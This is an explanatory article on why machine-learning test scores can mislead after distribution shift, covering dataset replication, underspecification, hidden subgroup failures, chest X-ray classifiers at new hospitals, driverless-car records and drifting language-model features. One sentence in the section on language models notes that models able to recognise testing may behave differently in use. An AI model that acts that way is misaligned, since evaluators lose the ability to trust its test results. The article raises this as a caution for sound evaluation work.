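The first bracket is the effect of developers tuning their models to the old test images. The second is the difference between the two distributions. The third is sampling error, which is unlikely to exceed one percentage point in either direction with 10,000 images.

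If tuning had caused the drop, the latest models should have lost the most, because researchers had been competing on the same images for almost ten years. Instead, better models generally lost less. On CIFAR-10 the relationship was roughly

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%,

so an improvement from 95% to 97% on the old images went with an improvement from about 87.9% to 91.2% on the new ones. The slope for ImageNet was 1.11. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop mainly to the middle bracket, and suspect small differences in how people selected the images.

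The researchers used ImageNet to test the influence of picture selection. Several workers looked at each candidate picture, and the picture's selection frequency is the share of them who said it showed the category. The researchers built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, all with correct labels.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
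|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

Changing only the rule for selecting test images moved the average score by 14 points, as much as the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the deep networks tested. Testers of a pedestrian detector could unintentionally raise its score the same way by discarding images on which their labellers disagree.

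Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the ImageNet drop to a statistical error in the matching. They compared it to flipping two piles of coins, one of two-headed coins and the other of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the few fair coins that land heads each time. Their results match those of the two-headed coins, but in the next ten flips they will land heads only about half the time. Similarly, a picture that most of its ten workers selected may have been lucky, and lucky pictures are more common in an unfiltered pool than in one that has already been filtered.

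Engstrom and colleagues use a simple model in which a share n/(n + α + β) of the rebuilt test set follows the desired distribution and the rest follows the unfiltered pool. Here n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe the pool. If α + β is 4, the share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with forty. In their experiment, 40 workers judged each image and selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. After correcting for this difference, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop.

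The correction makes the models look less brittle, since most of the drop came from images that people also found less clear, but the original score is still no better at predicting performance on new pictures. Experienced researchers following a documented procedure tried to reproduce a distribution and got a harder one without noticing, and someone compiling a test set for a car has no such procedure to follow.

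Recht and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to tolerate small changes to every pixel. Its results lay almost exactly on the line for the other models, so this kind of training gave no protection against the shift.

### Reusing a test set

Recht and colleagues offer two possible reasons why years of competition on the same images did so little harm. One is that researchers mostly use a test set to check whether a new model beats the best previous one, which reveals little about individual images. The other is that the networks they train may be so similar that few have a test score far from their true accuracy. But the experiment could not rule out that tuning had lowered all the new scores by about the same amount.

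Reusing a test set to choose among models is more misleading when the set is small. Suppose a developer trains 50 detectors that all have a true accuracy of 98.7%, scores them on the same 10,000 images, and keeps the best. If their errors are independent, the chosen detector will get about 9,895 images right, so its failure rate will appear to be 1.05% instead of 1.3%. If the developer instead chooses by the results on 100 wheelchair users, and each detector has a true detection rate of 90% for wheelchair users, the chosen detector will appear to find about 96%. Testers often have the least data on the groups they have the most reason to check closely.

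*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared ways of correcting networks that depend on misleading features. It chose the settings by performance on validation data, which developers set aside for such choices. Validation scores significantly overestimated the final test results for every method. In a task with celebrity portraits, selecting by these scores also led to a worse model than another setting would have given. Some groups had only two validation images. A network that is right half the time has a 25% chance of getting both right, so about 12 out of 50 such networks would get a perfect score on that group.

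Developers of language models have a related problem, because test questions may have been in the training data. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) examines methods for detecting this and reports that just over 60% of their verdicts were correct. One method needs text that the model has never seen but that comes from exactly the same distribution as the suspect text, so an auditor using it has the same problem as a tester who needs a perfectly matched sample to check a component. Another method generates synthetic text for the comparison, but on sets as small as a typical benchmark it mainly detected the difference between real and synthetic writing.

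### Predicting new scores from old ones

The straight line in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results suggested that a test score might still be useful after a shift if the line is known. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such lines with more than 3,000 trained models. For each pair of data sets, they trained many models on data from the first, tested each on held-out data from both, and plotted one accuracy against the other. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in scores on the second data set that a straight line accounts for.

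| Original data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Original images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
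| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it to another point on the same line.

The lines are straightest if one first converts each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function. Recht and colleagues showed how this could come about. Suppose each image has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and each model has a skill s. If the model gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), its overall accuracy is

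Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

For two test sets with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², this gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v,

where u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

Suppose both variances are 1 and the average difficulty rises by 0.5. A detector with 98.7% accuracy on the old images would then have 96.9% on the new ones, and one with 95% would have 90.2%. The first detector is still more accurate, but its failure rate has more than doubled. Recht and colleagues present this as a plausible model, not as the true explanation.

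Drawing such a line requires labelled data from the new conditions and several models to run on it. Engineers can then use the line to choose between detectors or predict how a new one will perform, but only in places where they have already tested other detectors.

Miller and colleagues also found shifts in which accuracy on the original data did not reliably predict accuracy on the new data. In one data set, the task is to recognise tumours in patches of breast tissue from several hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy on tissue from the hospitals that supplied the training data, accuracy on tissue from another hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Strong data augmentation, which means training on deliberately altered copies of the images, reduced this spread but did not eliminate it.

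### Equal scores, different behaviour

The tumour models differed in design as well as in results, whereas D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compared models of the same design. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The data and the score then do not determine which of these models the developer gets.

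To see whether the choice matters, they trained 50 copies of the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and other random steps. They did much the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on far more images. The table gives the average accuracy across the copies, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
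|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Strongly changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in varied settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary images. On pixelated images, their scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, which implies a gap of about 11 points between the best and worst of 50 copies. Scores on ordinary images did little or nothing to predict which copy would do best on the altered ones. The ResNet-50 copies differed much less on the brightness and varied-settings tests, so the amount of variation that ordinary scores miss depends on the shift.

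Even on ordinary ImageNet, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16% of images on average, so replacing one with the other would change those answers without changing the score.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in medical models. They trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only a random starting point. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four camera types in the training data, but their probabilities differed markedly for a fifth type that was not in the training data. A similar test of a skin-disease classifier was less conclusive. Accuracy varied between copies for several skin types, but the variation was larger than chance would readily explain for only one of them, and the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

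### How both findings can be true

A nearly perfect line and wide variation between equal scores seem to conflict, but they answer different questions. Suppose that models lie around a line with slope 1, and that their new scores scatter around it with a standard deviation r. If V is the variance of the old scores, then

R² = V / (V + r²).

If the scatter r is 1 percentage point, then among models of all kinds, whose old scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, R² is 100/101, or 99%, which is an excellent fit. Among copies of one model, whose old scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the same scatter gives an R² of 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, and no relationship is visible.

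The wide range of scores helps a researcher comparing ten years of models, but an engineer with a single detector is more interested in r. In the earlier example, the line predicted an accuracy of 96.9% after the shift. With r at 1 point, the true figure could easily be from about 95% to 99%, a failure rate of roughly 1% to 5%. For the tumour data, the scatter was so large that a score of 95% was almost useless for predicting accuracy at the new hospital.

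### Averages that hide a reversal

A model may depend on spurious correlations, meaning features that go with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. If so, improving its test score should sometimes make its results elsewhere worse. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most of the data sets that produced the straight lines cannot show how rare this is, because they do not contain the shifts that would break such correlations. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a dependence on spurious features, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. They recommend building tests around natural upheavals, such as a pandemic.

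*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that averaging results over new data can hide failures. It describes a program that searches the new data for subsets in which models with higher test scores do worse. The program found such subsets in widely used data sets, and some contained more than half of the new data.

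An example shows how this is consistent with a rising line. Suppose 30% of the patients at a new hospital have a condition that was easy to guess from an irrelevant marking on another hospital's images.

| | Other patients (70%) | Patients with the condition (30%) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the lower test score | 90% | 60% | 81.0% |
| Model with the higher test score | 95% | 52% | 82.1% |

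The model with the higher test score also averages higher at the new hospital, but it is the worse choice for nearly a third of the patients there. According to MIT EECS's account of the research, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another. For instance, models that were better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity.

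A program that searches many subsets will find some reversals by chance, and a subset chosen because models fail on it can't provide an unbiased failure rate. The researchers separated out the examples that most models get wrong, to avoid mistaking ordinary difficulty for a spurious correlation, and they report that the subsets make sense as groups. A hospital should still confirm such a finding with new patients from the same group before acting on it.

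Wrong training labels can make the line slope downward for the whole data set. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used handwritten digits whose colour was weakly related to the right answer, and gave some training images wrong labels. When few labels were wrong, models that did better on the original data also did better on new data where colour was a poorer guide, but when many were wrong, they did worse on the new data. The line also reversed with satellite images, but not if the researchers stopped training before the network had memorised the wrong labels. Developers can therefore make a rising line more likely by checking their labels.

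### Chest X-rays at other hospitals

Medical data provide a more realistic test than rebuilt collections, because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping. In an early example reported by Radiology Business, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine trained networks to recognise pneumonia and tested them on X-rays from three institutions. The networks did significantly worse on images from outside the hospital system that had supplied the training data.

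*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) shows that whether test results hold in operation can depend on what the tester measures. The study took two networks developed on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and ran them on two collections from elsewhere, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. One measure was the AUROC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen patient with a finding higher than one without it. For one of the networks, DenseNet-121, the average AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 on CheXpert and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on VinDr-CXR. The study attributes the rise to better labels, because specialists agreed on the VinDr-CXR labels, whereas a program extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

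A hospital needs a yes or a no for each patient, so it has to set a threshold on the score. The researchers set the thresholds on NIH data and left them unchanged. The table gives the sensitivity, which is the share of patients with a finding whom the network flags.

| Finding and network | New collection | Sensitivity at NIH | Sensitivity on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edema, DenseNet-121 | CheXpert | 42.4% | 0.8% |
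| Enlarged heart, DenseNet-121 | CheXpert | 40.9% | 13.6% |
| Collapsed lung tissue, ViT-B/16 | CheXpert | 49.5% | 70.0% |
| Lung scarring, ViT-B/16 | VinDr-CXR | 20.2% | 44.7% |

DenseNet-121 missed nearly every case of edema (fluid in the lungs) on CheXpert, although it still generally gave higher scores to patients with edema than to those without it, with an AUROC above 0.82. Both can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the scores are normally distributed and every score falls by 2.2 standard deviations, the order stays the same while sensitivity drops from 42.4% to 0.8%. The study does not establish that the scores fell uniformly, but if they did, the hospital could easily correct the problem by choosing a new threshold, for which it would need a sample of its own patients. About 375 patients with edema would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of around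 42% to within five points.

Success at a few other hospitals is also weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of patients, because each hospital counts as only one test when estimating the share of hospitals where a model will fail. If a model does well at three randomly chosen hospitals, the zero-failure bound supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that it would fail at fewer than 63% of all hospitals. To get that bound below 5%, the model would have to succeed at all of 59 randomly chosen hospitals. The same reasoning applies to a detector that developers test on a million images from three cities.

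### Crash records and unhandled situations

Driverless cars can accumulate evidence from their actual operating conditions, which removes some of the doubt about whether the sample is representative. But their crash records are averages, and a car with a good average can still handle some situations badly. For example, a recall of Waymo's driverless-car software was reported in December 2025 after some of the company's cars had driven past stopped school buses.

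An example with invented figures shows how a fleet can have such a fault and still have an excellent record. Suppose the fleet drives 100 million miles and has 80 crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had 300. That is 73% fewer, with a 95% interval of 67% to 79% fewer after allowing for chance in the 80 crashes, so the fleet is clearly safer than human drivers by this measure.

Suppose that the cars meet a stopped school bus once every 20,000 miles and wrongly pass it in 2% of cases. Over 100 million miles, they would have 5,000 encounters and commit 100 violations. If one violation in 1,000 injures someone, the expected number of injuries is 0.1. The crash record would look practically the same with or without the fault, because most dangerous manoeuvres cause no harm and so don't appear in it.

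Testers could have found a fault of this size before release with far fewer miles. A car that fails in 2% of encounters with stopped buses has only a 5% chance of passing all 149 in a random sample. But the testers would have had to decide to test stopped buses and include the arrangements of bus, lanes and traffic in which the car fails.

If the fleet avoids snow and motorways, it has to be compared with human drivers on similar roads and in similar weather. If people fail to report some of their minor crashes while the company reports all of its own, the fleet will look worse than it is. Driving 100 million miles is enough to compare injury rates but not death rates, because human drivers would have about a one in three chance of causing no deaths over that distance.

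The record also includes miles driven by earlier versions of the software. If a company corrects how its cars behave around school buses, the miles it counted before the correction were driven by different software from what the cars now run.

### Language models that change after the test

A language-model component can change even when the company that uses it hasn't changed the product. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, lists this among six categories of risk for assistants in clinical and other regulated software. The provider may release a new version of the model, someone may revise the standard instructions, or the documents the assistant consults may change. A feature that passed its tests can then behave differently even though the host program's code is the same. Zhou recommends rerunning a fixed set of questions after each change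 and monitoring the answers between changes. A large change in behaviour may also require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator, Zhou notes. These recommendations are based on published work and experience with one assistant for a clinical research platform, and Zhou does not measure how often updates cause failures.

Specialised training can also improve a test score at the expense of other tasks. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compared a model specialised by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, with the baseline model. If P is accuracy and D_k is a set of test questions at distance k in meaning from the training questions, the gain is

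Gain(k) = P(specialised model, D_k) − P(baseline model, D_k).

The specialised model clearly did better than the other model on questions like those in its training. Its lead shrank as the questions became less similar to the training questions, and on the least similar ones it did worse. A developer who had tested only on questions like the training ones would have chosen the specialised model for all uses, including those where it was worse.

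The shift is larger still for agents, language models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line, because an agent's inputs depend partly on its own earlier actions. Longer tasks also give it more opportunities to go wrong. If an agent takes an unacceptable action once in 10,000 steps, independently each time, it does so in 0.2% of 20-step tests and in 9.5% of 1,000-step jobs. A test of short tasks could therefore look very good even if the agent often failed on long jobs, with no change in its reliability per step. Test results are weaker evidence still for models that can recognise when someone is testing them, because such models may behave differently in use.

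### Testing the component where it will work

The most direct way to check whether a component's test result holds in operation is to compare it with results on a random sample from operation. Engineers can often do this before the component controls anything, by installing it in ordinary vehicles and recording its outputs while a person drives. They choose moments at random, have people label the images from those moments without seeing the component's outputs, and count the failures.

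Checking a moderate failure rate in operation takes surprisingly few images. Suppose a detector's test error was 1.3%, and the engineers would not accept 2.6% in operation. If they allow a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the detector and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the formula that Wiesbrock uses for two competing rates gives about 1,200 independent images. These should come from as many places as possible, because images from one town would not show whether the detector works in another. Taking 20 images from each of 60 towns would show this, at least on average.

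If one image in 250 contains a wheelchair user, a sample of that size includes only about five, so rare groups still need separate tests. Like any random test, the sample also can't show that a component meets the strictest targets.

Engineers can also find out in advance how much of the detector's behavior the test score leaves undetermined. They can use D'Amour and colleagues' procedure, training ten or more copies of the detector with different random seeds and running them all on images with conditions missing from the training data, such as a new camera or heavy rain. If the copies agree, the training procedure handles those conditions consistently, though all the copies may be wrong. If they differ widely, a good test score gives no reason to trust the copy installed in the car under those conditions, and the developers have to test that copy in them.

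None of these results is permanent, because new kinds of vehicle appear on the roads, cameras age, and cities change their signs. Engineers can detect the effects of these changes by repeating the random sample at intervals, and they need a new sample after any retraining. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd include the continued validity of a safety argument among the things engineers may be unsure of, and conclude that engineers must keep refining the argument after release.
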